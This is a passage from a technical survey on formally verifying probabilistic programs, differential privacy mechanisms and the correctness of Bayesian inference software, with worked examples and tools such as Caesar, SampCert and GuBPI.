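For a probability, or any other quantity between 0 and 1, the largest solution is the *weakest liberal pre-expectation*, which counts runs that never end as 1 instead of 0. The mirrored rule therefore proves a lower bound on the probability that the program either ends in a good state or runs forever. If the program ends with probability 1, the same bound holds for the probability that it ends in a good state.

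Proving a lower bound on an unbounded quantity such as c takes more than termination. One common condition, from the optional stopping theorem, is that the expected number of passes is finite and the average size of the change in I per pass stays below a fixed limit. The coin loop takes two flips on average, and each flip changes the invariant c + 1 by 1, so c + 1 is a valid lower bound too. The function with 2^c fails this condition because its changes keep growing.

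Stopping the loop after a fixed number of iterations gives a correct lower bound without any of these conditions. For the coin loop, stopping after five flips gives 0.81, but no fixed number of flips gives the true value of 1.

Checking that a program ends with probability 1 is very hard. No algorithm can decide for every ordinary program whether it stops (the halting problem), but if a program does stop, running it long enough will show this. For a random program, exploring more runs only gives a growing lower bound on the probability of stopping, such as 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 for the coin loop, and no finite part of this sequence shows that the probability is 1. Batz and colleagues note that termination is provably harder to reason about for probabilistic programs than for classical ones. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide, for all probabilistic programs, whether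 they stop with probability 1.

Checking an upper bound on an expected value is also undecidable, but less severely so. The cut-off values will eventually exceed a false bound, but a true bound may never be proved.

### The Caesar tool

Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, describe an open-source tool that automates this reasoning after five years of development. Its input language, HeyVL, combines the program, its specification and the proof rules. The coin loop looks like this, adapted from their example:

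```
coproc coin_loop(start: UInt) -> (c: UInt)
  pre start + 1
  post c
{
  var running: Bool = true
  c = start
  @invariant(ite(running, c + 1, c))
  while running {
    var success: Bool = flip(0.5)
    if success { c = c + 1 } else { running = false }
  }
}
```

The keyword `coproc` asks for an upper bound, and `proc` would ask for a lower one. The `post` line gives the quantity to average at the end, and the `pre` line gives the claimed bound in terms of the input. In the invariant, `ite` means "if, then, else". Caesar then does the following:

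1. It replaces the loop by checks without loops that encode the chosen proof rule.
2. It works backwards through the program with the rules for weakest pre-expectations. The result is a formula in HeyLo, a logic whose formulas have non-negative numbers or infinity as values.
3. It simplifies the formula and passes it to Z3, a solver for logical formulas about numbers and other data. For the coin loop, one of the questions amounts to whether any c satisfies 0.5(c + 2) + 0.5c > c + 1.
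4. If Z3 shows that no state violates the claim, the proof is complete. Z3 may also find a counterexample or fail to decide.

If the user writes c + 1 as the invariant for all states, Caesar marks the line and warns that the invariant might not be inductive. The claimed bound is still true, so this kind of failure does not refute it.

Caesar offers about a dozen proof rules, including k-induction, the optional stopping theorem and loop unrolling, which cuts a loop off as above. Some rules compute an upper bound on the true value, and others, including unrolling, compute a lower bound. Unrolling the coin loop to five flips gives 0.81, which correctly refutes the claim that the expected value is at most 0.8. A careless user could also take it as proof that the expected value is at most 0.9, which a lower bound can't show. Caesar warns about unsound combinations of rule and claim.

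A more practical example is the bounded retransmission protocol, which sends a file in packets over an unreliable channel. Each attempt to send a packet fails with probability 1%, and the protocol gives up when one packet has failed `maxTries` times. The claim is that it gives up with probability at most

1 − (1 − 0.01^maxTries)^packets.

With two tries, a given packet fails with probability 0.01² = 0.0001, and the bound for 100 packets is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The bound is 63% with one try and 0.01% with three. A single proof covers any number of packets and tries.

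The invariant must also describe the situation in the middle of a transmission. If s packets have arrived and the current one has failed f times, the probability of giving up is

1 − (1 − 0.01^(maxTries − f)) · (1 − 0.01^maxTries)^(packets − s − 1).

Someone has to find this formula, which is more complicated than the claim itself. Z3 also has no complete method for powers with a variable exponent, so the user has to define them by rules such as a^(n+1) = a · a^n, which a solver can apply forever. Caesar can limit how often the solver applies these rules, but the solver may then fail to reach an answer.

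Users must supply the invariants in both Caesar and the method of Batz and colleagues, who found theirs by guessing. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the tool checks the invariant before using it. Finding invariants is therefore a suitable task for automatic search or language models, and Schröer and colleagues plan to add both.

No such check applies to the program or the claim. The retransmission model assumes that every attempt fails with probability 1%, regardless of what happened before. If losses come in bursts, so that a second attempt fails half the time, a packet fails twice with probability 0.5%. Over 100 packets, the protocol then gives up with probability 39%, although the proof about the model is still correct.

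### Finite models

Probabilistic model checking needs no invariants if the program has finitely many states. Tools such as Storm and PRISM build a model of all reachable states and the probabilities of moving between them. They then solve a system of equations for the probability of an event from each state. For one packet and two tries, let p₀ be the probability of eventually giving up, measured from the start, and p₁ the same probability after one failure. The equations are p₀ = 0.01 · p₁ and p₁ = 0.01, so p₀ = 0.0001.

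With 100 packets and 2 tries, the protocol has 200 states in which it is still sending, which is very few for a model checker. Model checking is the easier method if only this configuration matters. But it gives a number for that configuration alone, and any other choice of packets and tries requires another run, whereas the invariant proves the formula for all of them.

Caesar includes this method as a second backend. It translates a suitable HeyVL program into a Markov decision process, which can have both random choices and choices made by an adversary or a controller, and Storm computes the expected values. The translation ignores invariants and other proof annotations.

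The coin loop has infinitely many states because c can grow without limit. A model checker can explore only some of them, for example those up to c = 20. The chance of reaching 20 from zero is less than one in a million, so exploring these states is enough to bound a probability closely. But an upper bound on the expected value of c also needs an argument about how large c gets in the runs that go past 20.

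### Conditioning on observations

Programs that describe statistical models often contain `observe(φ)`, which keeps only the runs in which φ holds. Scenic's `require` has the same effect. Under the rule for weakest pre-expectations, every run that violates φ counts as zero. To get the conditional average, we divide the resulting average by the probability that no observation fails. This probability includes runs that never end, if they violate no observation.

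Suppose D draws the applicant's group as well as the income, 30% of applicants are disadvantaged, and the model approves 45% of those. After we add `observe(group = disadvantaged)`, the probability that the observation holds and the applicant is approved is 0.3 · 0.45 = 0.135, and the probability that the observation holds is 0.3. Dividing the first by the second gives the group's approval rate, 0.45. The demographic parity ratio is the quotient of two such conditional probabilities, one for each group.

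Bounding a quotient from above takes an upper bound on the top and a lower bound on the bottom, and separate errors can multiply. Batz and colleagues give an example with a loop that adds up M random numbers between 0 and 1 and observes that each is at most 1/2. Each number then averages 1/4, so the conditional average of the sum is M/4. Their verified upper bound is

1.5M / (8 · 0.5^M).

The bound is 0.375 for M = 1, where the true value is 0.25, and 1,920 for M = 10, where the true value is 2.5. The proof is correct, but the bound is useless for larger M. The denominator is exact, and the error comes from the invariant for the numerator, which does not shrink as more runs violate an observation.

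The size of the data is another obstacle. A statistical model may condition on thousands of observations, and Batz and colleagues expect programs of this size to be too large for current solvers. An inference engine usually approximates the answer for such models, and whether the engine is correct is a separate question.

### Continuous distributions

If a program draws a number from a continuous range, the average becomes an integral, which solvers for formulas handle badly. Batz and colleagues replace the integral with Riemann sums. They split the range from 0 to 1 into N equal pieces and use the function's highest value on each piece for an upper bound on the integral, or its lowest value for a lower bound.

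Their main example estimates π. The program draws M random points in a square of side 1 and counts those within distance 1 of one corner. On average, it counts a fraction π/4 of the points, about 0.785. With N = 16, the grid has 256 small squares, and the upper sum counts a small square fully if any part of it lies within the quarter circle. The table gives the best bound that Caesar proved for each N and the time it took. Each bound holds for every M.

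| Pieces per side | Bound on hits per point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.03 s |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.05 s |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.38 s |
| 16 | 0.837 | 10.05 s |
| 32 | none | stopped after 180 s |

The tool doesn't need to compute the highest value on a piece, which would be hard. To show that the maximum is at most 0.85, it only has to show that every value is at most 0.85, and solvers can check claims of this form. To encode this, the program picks one of the N pieces at random and lets an adversary choose any point within it. Caesar already supported both kinds of choice, so it could verify continuous programs without new features.

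Simpler substitutes would be unsound. For example, replacing both random coordinates with their average of 1/2 would put every point inside the quarter circle, so the program would count 1 hit per point instead of an average of 0.785.

The pieces may have to be fine when a model is close to the threshold. With a cut-off of 53,000, the lender's model has a true demographic parity ratio of 0.802, just above the threshold. With 16 pieces, the approval rate is between 62.5% and 68.75% for advantaged applicants and between 50% and 56.25% for disadvantaged ones, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.90. With 1,000 pieces, the lower bound on the ratio rises to 0.8015 and the model passes. This is feasible because there is only one random draw per applicant. The size of the formula can grow as N^k for k random draws, so a D with many continuous attributes would make it too large to be practical.

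For programs without loops that use only polynomial arithmetic, the upper and lower sums approach the true value as N grows. With loops, the upper sum can fail to approach it. Batz and colleagues describe a program that draws a random number z between 0 and 1 and searches for a fraction equal to it. The program stops only if z is rational, which has probability zero. But every piece contains rational numbers, so the upper bound on the probability of stopping is 1 for every N.

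The method directly supports only uniform draws. Other distributions require a formula that converts a uniform draw into a draw from the desired distribution, and the formula for a bell curve uses arithmetic that the solver cannot decide. The method can therefore handle the lender's flat income ranges but not the more realistic bell curves. Schröer and colleagues expect machine-learning software to be difficult for Caesar because it uses continuous distributions heavily, and they plan a larger library of these distributions.

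### Keeping the formulas small

Even without continuous draws, the formulas can become too large. Basgöze and colleagues give the example of a program that loops over an array of N numbers. For each positive entry, it flips a fair coin and sets x to zero on heads. The expected final value of x is its initial value divided by 2^k, where k is the number of positive entries. Written as a list of cases, the formula has a separate case for each combination of positive and non-positive entries, which is over a million cases for N = 20.

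A decision diagram avoids this repetition. It is a graph of yes-or-no questions in which paths that lead to the same remaining function share a node. In the array example, each question is whether an entry is positive, and the remaining function depends only on the number of positive entries so far. The diagram for N = 20 needs about 230 nodes, and its size grows with the square of N. Engineers have long used such diagrams to verify hardware and finite models. Basgöze and colleagues extend them to programs with unbounded integers and arrays, where the questions can be arbitrary logical formulas.

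Some paths in such a diagram are impossible, such as one that requires a number to be both below 1 and above 3. A solver can find and remove these paths. For a program that counts heads and tails and observes after each flip that one count does not exceed the other, removing them reduced the diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

The resulting tool, DDSolve, verified a distributed-systems protocol with 25 participants, whereas Caesar verified it with at most 5. For programs with arrays, the limit rose from 5 entries to hundreds. Most of Caesar's own benchmarks were too small to benefit, because Caesar finished them within 0.1 seconds, less time than DDSolve needs to start.

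DDSolve was also faster than Storm's decision-diagram engine on two of three families of finite programs, given enough processor threads. Neither was clearly faster on the third. These comparisons depend heavily on the choice of programs, and Basgöze and colleagues wrote some of the benchmarks themselves. Schröer and colleagues say the field still lacks a stable benchmark set.

Removing impossible paths can also take more time than it saves. In two proofs by k-induction, a few such steps slowed DDSolve enough that Caesar was faster. In a program that randomly copies array entries one place to the right, DDSolve did not shrink the diagram and lost its advantage. When the expected values involve products of variables, the solver calls are often too slow to be practical.

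## Proving that a randomised computation protects privacy

An expected value describes a single run of a program. Differential privacy compares two runs, one on a dataset x and one on an adjacent dataset x′, which differs from x in one person's data. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of outputs,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) ∈ S].

As before, a smaller privacy parameter ε means stricter privacy.

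The probabilities here come only from A's random choices. The property covers all datasets, so a proof does not need to assume or justify a data distribution D. Because it is a property of the algorithm rather than its output, inspecting a trained model cannot establish privacy. A private algorithm and a non-private one could both have produced the same model.

Suppose the lender asks applicants whether they have ever missed a payment. Each applicant answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Someone who missed a payment says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who did not says "yes" with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. The ratio for "no" is also 3, in the other direction, so this scheme, called randomised response, has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who thought an applicant had a 10% chance of having missed a payment would raise that to 25% after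 hearing "yes". The lender can still estimate the overall rate. If a share p of applicants missed a payment, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 35% "yes" answers suggest a true rate of about 20%.

### Why tests and hand proofs fall short

Tests can refute a privacy claim. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) describes a tool that runs an algorithm many times and looks for outputs whose frequencies suggest a violation of the bound. But tests cover only some datasets and can miss rare failures. An algorithm that publishes the whole file once in a billion runs violates ε-differential privacy for every ε, yet would almost certainly pass a million test runs.

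A dishonest developer can defeat testing. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that trains privately unless part of the submitted dataset contains a valid digital signature, in which case it runs a different algorithm that can reveal the data. An auditor who only submits datasets and examines the resulting models cannot forge the signature, so the service passes every feasible test.

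Proofs on paper have also been wrong. The best-known case involves the sparse vector technique, which identifies the counts in a long series that exceed a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold and to each count, and it stops after c "above" answers. The "below" answers do not add to the privacy loss, however many there are. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, compared six variants and found that four did not provide the claimed guarantee of ε-differential privacy.

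| Where the variant appeared | Main fault | Actual guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture notes, 2011 | publishes the noisy counts | no finite ε |
| Frequent-itemset mining, 2014 | too little noise on the counts | (1 + 6c)ε/4 |
| Feature selection, 2014 | no noise on the counts, no limit on "above" answers | no finite ε |
| Publishing high-dimensional data, 2015 | too little noise, no limit on "above" answers | no finite ε |

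Itemset mining uses values of c from 50 to 400, so the true parameter there is between 75 and 600 times the claimed one.

The counts need noise as well as the threshold. Suppose two regions have 10 and 11 applicants, and replacing one person changes these counts to 11 and 10. If only the threshold has noise, the answers "below, above" can occur on the first dataset, when the noisy threshold falls between 10 and 11, but not on the second, where the threshold would have to be both above 11 and at most 10.

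Lyu and colleagues trace the error to an argument that works when the answers are all "below" or all "above". The two cases require moving the threshold in opposite directions, so the argument fails when the answers are mixed. In *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) argued that a generalised form of these variants is not private for any finite ε, but Lyu and colleagues found a mistake in that proof too.

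A correct proof can also fail to describe the running code. The standard way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The proof assumes real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that the usual noise-generating formula produces some of these numbers too often and others never. In one of his examples, the output 1.5 + 2 · 2⁻⁵² can occur if the true count is 1 but not if it is 0, while 1.5 + 3 · 2⁻⁵² can occur only if it is 0. A single output can therefore reveal the exact count. All four publicly available general-purpose systems had this flaw. Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022), in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, found a related weakness in several open-source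 libraries.

### Pairing the random choices of two runs

A proof of differential privacy has to compare two distributions of outputs. *Coupling* makes this comparison by pairing each random choice in one run with a choice in the other, so that both runs give the same output, and then adding up the privacy loss from the pairing.

Take a count to which the lender adds Laplace noise. One person changes the count by at most 1, say from 45 to 46. Noise v has probability density

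(1/2b) · e^(−|v|/b),

where b is the scale of the noise. We pair noise v in the run with 45 with noise v − 1 in the run with 46, so both runs publish 45 + v. Moving the noise by 1 changes its density by a factor of at most e^(1/b). If b = 1/ε, this factor is e^ε. Adding up over all noise values that put the output in S gives exactly the inequality in the definition. For ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, so the published count is off by 2 on average.

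In general, a shift of d adds |d|/b to the privacy loss. By the composition theorem, the losses from several published results add up, so publishing ten counts at ε = 0.5 each gives a total loss of 5. The theorem gives no finite bound for the sparse vector technique, which may process any number of counts, but a coupling can give one.

In *LightDP*, Zhang and Kifer (2016) give an example in which the threshold is 4 and the algorithm stops after one "above". The threshold noise has scale 2/ε and the count noise has scale 4/ε. The counts are 2, 3 and 5 on x, and 3, 3 and 4 on x′.

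| | Noisy threshold | Noisy counts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run on x | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4, 3 + 0 = 3, 5 + 0 = 5 | below, below, above |
| The paired run on x′ | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5, 3 + 0 = 3, 4 + 2 = 6 | below, below, above |

The pairing raises the threshold noise by 1. A count that was below the threshold can rise by at most 1, so it stays below without any change to its noise and adds nothing to the privacy loss. A count that was above may fall by 1 while the threshold rises by 1, so its noise has to rise by 2. The threshold shift adds 1/(2/ε) = ε/2 to the privacy loss and the count shift adds 2/(4/ε) = ε/2, for a total of ε.

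### Relational logics and LightDP

Relational program logics turn such arguments into rules that a computer can check. A statement in these logics relates the variables of two runs of a program before and after execution, for example "if the counts differ by at most 1, the outputs are equal", and includes a bound on the privacy loss. Zhang and Kifer found that existing logics could handle the sparse vector technique but required programmers to supply intricate proof details, which a small change to the code could invalidate.

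Their language, LightDP, which Wing cites as related work, moves most of this effort to a type checker. The type of each numerical variable records how far apart its values are in the two runs. A proof has four steps:

1. The programmer, or an inference engine, chooses a shift for each noise variable. The shift can depend on the state, such as 2 if the answer is "above" and 0 otherwise.
2. The type checker asks the solver Z3 whether both runs always take the same branches. The types also ensure that their outputs are equal.
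3. LightDP replaces each random draw by an arbitrary number and adds the cost of its shift to a new variable.
4. An ordinary verification tool proves that this variable never exceeds the privacy budget, whatever the arbitrary numbers are.

For the sparse vector technique with a limit of c "above" answers, the result looks like this, leaving out the list of answers:

```
cost := 0
noise := any number; cost := cost + ε/2
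threshold := T + noise
above := 0; i := 0
while above < c {
  noise := any number
  if count[i] + noise >= threshold {
    cost := cost + ε/(2c); above := above + 1
  }
  i := i + 1
}
```

This program contains no probabilities. The invariant is that `cost` equals ε/2 + `above` · ε/(2c) and `above` never exceeds c, so `cost` never exceeds ε. The programmer supplies only this invariant and the final bound. Other shifts are also valid, such as 2 for the threshold and 3 for "above" counts, but with c = 1 they raise `cost` to 7ε/4. LightDP searched for the valid shifts with the smallest `cost` and found the ones in the example.

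LightDP has limits that matter for machine learning. It proves only the strict definition with a single parameter ε. It rejects a product of two numbers unless each number is the same in both runs, and much of the arithmetic in training breaks this rule. It also assumes perfect Laplace noise, so it could accept a program with the flaw that Mironov found.

### SampCert: proofs that include the noise

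de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, address the noise itself. Their library, SampCert, contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

The library handles composition through a general interface, which works with any definition of privacy that meets three conditions. Privacy losses must add up when one algorithm builds on another's result, further processing of a private result must not increase the loss, and the definition must imply a weaker standard form of differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. De Medeiros and colleagues proved these conditions for ε-differential privacy and for zero-concentrated differential privacy, a relaxation suited to Gaussian noise.

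A proof written against the interface then holds for both definitions. For example, the lender could publish how many applicants fall into each of ten income bands. If each count is private with parameter ε/10, all ten together are private with parameter ε, and the general proof of this takes fewer than 50 lines. For ε-differential privacy, an extension to the interface uses the fact that each applicant belongs to only one band, so each count can use the full ε and needs only a tenth of the noise.

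To avoid floating-point numbers, SampCert draws whole numbers, using algorithms from *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* and from IBM's library diffprivlib. The discrete Laplace distribution gives each integer z a probability proportional to e^(−|z|/t), where t is the scale. One sampler works as follows:

1. Toss a biased coin that succeeds with probability e^(−1/t) until it fails, and count the successes.
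2. Toss a fair coin to choose the sign.
3. If the result is "minus zero", start again, because zero would otherwise come up twice as often as it should.

A program can generate an event with probability exactly e^(−1/t), even though that number is irrational. For q between 0 and 1, the program tosses coins with success probabilities q, q/2, q/3 and so on until one fails. The chance that the first failure comes on an odd-numbered toss is 1 − q + q²/2 − q³/6 + …, which equals e^(−q). If q is a fraction, every step needs only whole-number arithmetic and random bytes.

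De Medeiros and colleagues proved that the samplers stop with probability 1 and return each integer with exactly the probability given by the formula. They handle loops like the coin-tossing one by unrolling them and showing that the probability of each possible result reaches its correct value after some number of passes and then stays there. In the coin loop, a given count can occur only after one particular number of tosses, so the proof requires two short inductions and no invariant about probabilities.

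The discrete Gaussian sampler draws values from the discrete Laplace distribution and accepts each one with a probability chosen so that the accepted values follow a bell curve on the integers. The proof that this noise protects privacy uses Fourier analysis, which Lean's mathematics library already contained.

SampCert also includes a privacy proof for the sparse vector technique. The textbook version does not cover whether the algorithm stops, and it might not stop if the counts could fall forever. De Medeiros and colleagues therefore had to add a condition, which holds, for example, if no count can fall below a fixed minimum.

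The verified code is fast enough for practical use. In Python, SampCert's Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as the implementation published with the original algorithm. IBM's diffprivlib was faster for small standard deviations, but its running time grows in proportion to the standard deviation, while SampCert's stays constant because it switches between two Laplace samplers. Both samplers provably have the same distribution, so this optimisation needed only superficial changes to the privacy proofs.

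Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers in its differential privacy product. It has not deployed SampCert's verified queries, such as the histogram, because they would be harder to integrate into its optimised database. If the surrounding code underestimates how much one person can change a result, the noise will be too small and the result will leak information, even if the noise is sampled correctly.

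Some steps between the proof and the running sampler are also trusted rather than proved. Amazon's version goes through an unverified translation from Lean to Dafny, another verification language, and from there to Python. A second route needs 57 lines of trusted C++. Both depend on correct compilers and truly random bytes from the operating system. The proofs also don't cover running time. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) showed that the time taken to draw discrete noise can reveal its size.

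### How far the proofs reach into private training

The standard method for training neural networks privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step picks a random batch of examples and computes each one's gradient, the direction in which that example would adjust the model. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C, sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the sum, and uses the result to update the model. Google used differentially private training for its language model VaultGemma.

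Gaussian noise does not satisfy the strict definition for any finite ε, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit in their tails. Analysts therefore often use Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an average of this ratio raised to a power α. If one person can shift the sum by at most C, each step costs αC²/(2σ²), and these costs add up. A total cost of ρ then gives the version with δ, where

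ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

With 1,000 steps, σ = 100C and δ = 0.00001, choosing α = 16 gives ε of about 1.6. With σ = C, even the best α gives ε of about 650, which is too large to offer useful protection. This calculation does not account for the random choice of batches. A person who is absent from most batches has less influence on the model, so an analysis that includes this effect can give a much stronger privacy guarantee for the same noise, although it is harder to carry out.

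*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (Sato, October 2026) formalises part of this theory in the proof assistant Isabelle. It covers the Gaussian mechanism, composition, several conversions to ε and δ, and a bound for gradient descent with random batches. Sato calls this bound a "rough evaluation", so it may be looser than the bounds used in practice. The library also uses ideal real-valued noise, whereas Jin and colleagues successfully attacked the floating-point noise in privately trained deep networks.

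The pen-and-paper analysis of DP-SGD is also still changing. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) gives a corrected analysis and discusses a recent variant that divides the noisy sum by the batch size. When batches are random, one person's presence can change the batch size and therefore the scale of the noise, so a proof for the undivided sum does not automatically apply to the variant.

Even a complete proof about the training code would not show outsiders that the developer ran that code. Bell and colleagues designed a cryptographic protocol that lets the developer prove this code was run without revealing the data or the model. Their training algorithm solves a series of optimisation problems and adds noise to each solution. Checking that a solution is nearly optimal takes less work than finding it, so for n examples the verifier has to check only n gradients and about log₂ n noise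 values per model parameter (16 for 60,000 examples).

In a test with logistic regression on a dataset the size of MNIST, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method that checked DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee requires a convex loss function, one whose graph has no separate valleys. The loss functions of neural networks generally aren't convex. Existing cryptographic proofs for DP-SGD have to check nearly all of the training computation.

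## Proving that inference, training and statistical test code is correct

A privacy proof can be valid while the code that draws the noise violates the proven guarantee. Code that fits and tests models can fail in the same way, so whether the method has a guarantee and whether the code implements the method are separate questions. Most guarantees also have conditions, so even correct code can give a wrong answer when those conditions don't hold.

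Wrong machine-learning code rarely crashes. Aiken (2015), in *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, expected AI software to degrade gracefully under many kinds of implementation error, which makes the errors hard to find by testing. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, give an example. A programmer needs the average log-density of a standard bell curve at points drawn from another bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In one dimension, the correct formula is

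−½(σ² + μ² + ln 2π),

but the programmer writes −μ² instead of +μ². With σ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the two versions give −1.424 and −1.414, and with μ = 0 they agree exactly. In a training objective, the correct term pulls μ towards zero and the wrong one pushes it away. The model still trains, only worse than expected, and the developer will probably suspect noisy data or a poor choice of model first.

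### Guaranteed bounds on a posterior

Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing what someone believes before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. The observer who raised an applicant's probability of a missed payment from 10% to 25% after hearing "yes" computed a posterior. The posterior probability of each possibility is its prior probability times the probability of the data under it, divided by the sum of these products over all possibilities. In most realistic models nobody can compute that sum, so an inference engine draws approximate samples from the posterior instead. For many sampling methods, theory guarantees that the samples eventually approach the posterior, but not how soon.

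*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) shows how inference can go wrong. A lost pedestrian starts at a random distance of up to 3 km from home and repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in either direction until reaching home. A step counter, accurate to about 0.1 km, then shows a total of 1.1 km. Two standard algorithms gave clearly different posteriors for the starting point. One was importance sampling, which runs the program many times and weights each run by how well it fits the data. The other was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients to explore the possibilities, as implemented in the probabilistic programming language Pyro.

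Their tool, GuBPI, settles the question with bounds that involve no sampling. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Divide the range of each random draw into intervals. A combination of intervals, called a box, stands for all the runs whose draws fall inside it.
2. Run the program on intervals instead of numbers. If the total distance in a box is between 0.9 and 1.0 km, the weight of each run (the density of the step counter's reading) is between 0.54 and 2.42.
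3. Multiply the probability of each box by its lowest and highest weight, and add up the results to get a lower and an upper bound.
4. Stop following runs beyond a chosen depth, and bound what remains. The distance walked can only grow, so a pedestrian who has already covered 1.6 km will end with a weight of at most 0.000015.

After 84 minutes, the bounds were tight enough to rule out the HMC samples, while the importance samples lay within them. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, trace the error to an undocumented assumption. Pyro's implementation seems to require the same number of random draws in every run, but the pedestrian's number of steps varies.

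The usual statistical check is simulation-based calibration. It draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data using that parameter, runs the inference engine, and records the true parameter's rank among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, all ranks should be equally common. The table compares running times on three models for which Pyro's HMC gives wrong results.

| Model | GuBPI | Calibration |
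|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two bell curves, one dimension | 39 seconds | 1 hour |
| The same in two dimensions | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Pedestrian | 1.5 hours | over 300 hours (estimated) |

GuBPI's main weakness, shown in the second row, is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of random draws. Beutner and colleagues recommend GuBPI mainly for testing inference engines on small programs.

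They also found problems in other analysis tools. One solver that aims for exact answers had cut off an unbounded loop after a fixed number of passes, which created a spike at 10 in the posterior that the original program does not have. On another program, an older tool put a probability between 0.55 and 0.56, while GuBPI put it between 0.0003 and 0.0004. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. A proof that a bounding method is sound doesn't rule out mistakes in the tool that implements it.

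GuBPI bounds probabilities but cannot bound the average of a quantity that has no upper limit. Diabolo, a tool built by Zaiser and colleagues, often can. They illustrate it with a puzzle in which someone throws a fair die until it shows 6, and every throw turns out to be even. The average number of throws is then 1.5. Most people say 3, which would be right for a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6. With an ordinary die, a long series is more likely to contain an odd number, so the condition favours short ones. The probability of finishing on throw n with only even numbers is (1/3)^(n−1) · 1/6. These probabilities add up to 1/4, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities of each series length under the condition, which average to 1.5 throws.

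Diabolo's simpler method follows the loop for a fixed number of passes and bounds the rest. After five throws, only 1/243 of the probability belongs to runs that are still going and have met the condition so far. However those runs end, the posterior probability of finishing in one throw must be between 0.659 and 0.686 (the true value is 2/3). This does not bound the average number of throws, because the remaining runs could be arbitrarily long. A second method therefore tries to prove that each pass multiplies the remaining probability by at most a fixed factor, here 1/3, which also limits how much long runs add to the average.

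Diabolo finds this factor by solving polynomial inequalities, so users don't have to supply an invariant as they do in Caesar. Some programs have no such factor, and for large programs the inequalities can be too hard to solve. Diabolo handles only whole-number variables and discrete distributions, so it cannot analyse the pedestrian example.

### Checking that a variational problem makes sense

For models that contain neural networks, engines often use variational inference, which replaces sampling from the posterior with optimisation. The user writes a second, simpler program called a guide, with adjustable parameters θ. The engine adjusts θ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the guide's distribution q to the posterior p. This divergence is the average of ln(q/p) under q.

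*Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Lee, Yu et al., 2019) reports that this quantity was undefined in a regression example on Pyro's website. The model draws the noise level σ uniformly between 0 and 10, but the guide draws it from a normal distribution, initially with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. The guide can produce negative values, which have probability zero under the model, so the ratio q/p divides by zero. At the initial setting, a negative value is 20 standard deviations from the mean and will never turn up in testing. If training moved the mean to 0.05 and left the standard deviation unchanged, about 16% of the draws would be negative.

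The obvious repair, making the guide uniform between 0 and 10 as well, leaves the divergence defined but infinite. If the regression line misses a data point by r, the divergence includes the average of r²/(2σ²), which is infinite because the uniform guide allows σ to be arbitrarily close to zero.

Training can fail even when the divergence is finite. In another example, the guide draws a value uniformly between θ − 1 and θ + 1. A common method, the score estimator, estimates the gradient by multiplying ln(q/p) by the derivative of ln q with respect to θ. Within the guide's range, the density q is 1/2 whatever θ is, so this derivative and every gradient estimate are zero. If training starts at θ = 3, it stays there and appears to have converged, although the best value is 1. The code implements the formula correctly, but the formula's derivation swaps a derivative and an integral, which is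 invalid here because the edges of the range move with θ.

Lee and colleagues wrote a static analysis, which examines Pyro code without running it, to check for the first kind of error. It verifies that the model and guide use the same random variables and that the guide never produces a value that is impossible under the model. The published paper reports that, of eight representative examples from Pyro's website, six passed, one had a bug and one used an inference engine in a non-standard way. A pass rules out mismatched ranges but not an infinite divergence or a biased gradient. The paper gives conditions that rule out those two problems, but the tool does not check whether the conditions hold.

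*Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* (Lee, Rival and Yang, 2022) addresses part of the gradient problem. The pathwise estimator is usually less noisy than the score estimator, but it requires the program to be differentiable in the relevant variables. An "if" statement can violate this requirement by making the density jump. The analysis finds the differentiable parts of a program and uses the pathwise estimator there and the score estimator elsewhere. For 13 Pyro examples, it reproduced Pyro's default choices, which had not previously been proved sound, and showed that they meet the differentiability requirement. Showing that the gradients are correct on average still requires a separate proof of a further regularity condition. The automatic check in *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024)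 also omits one condition of that paper's correctness theorem.

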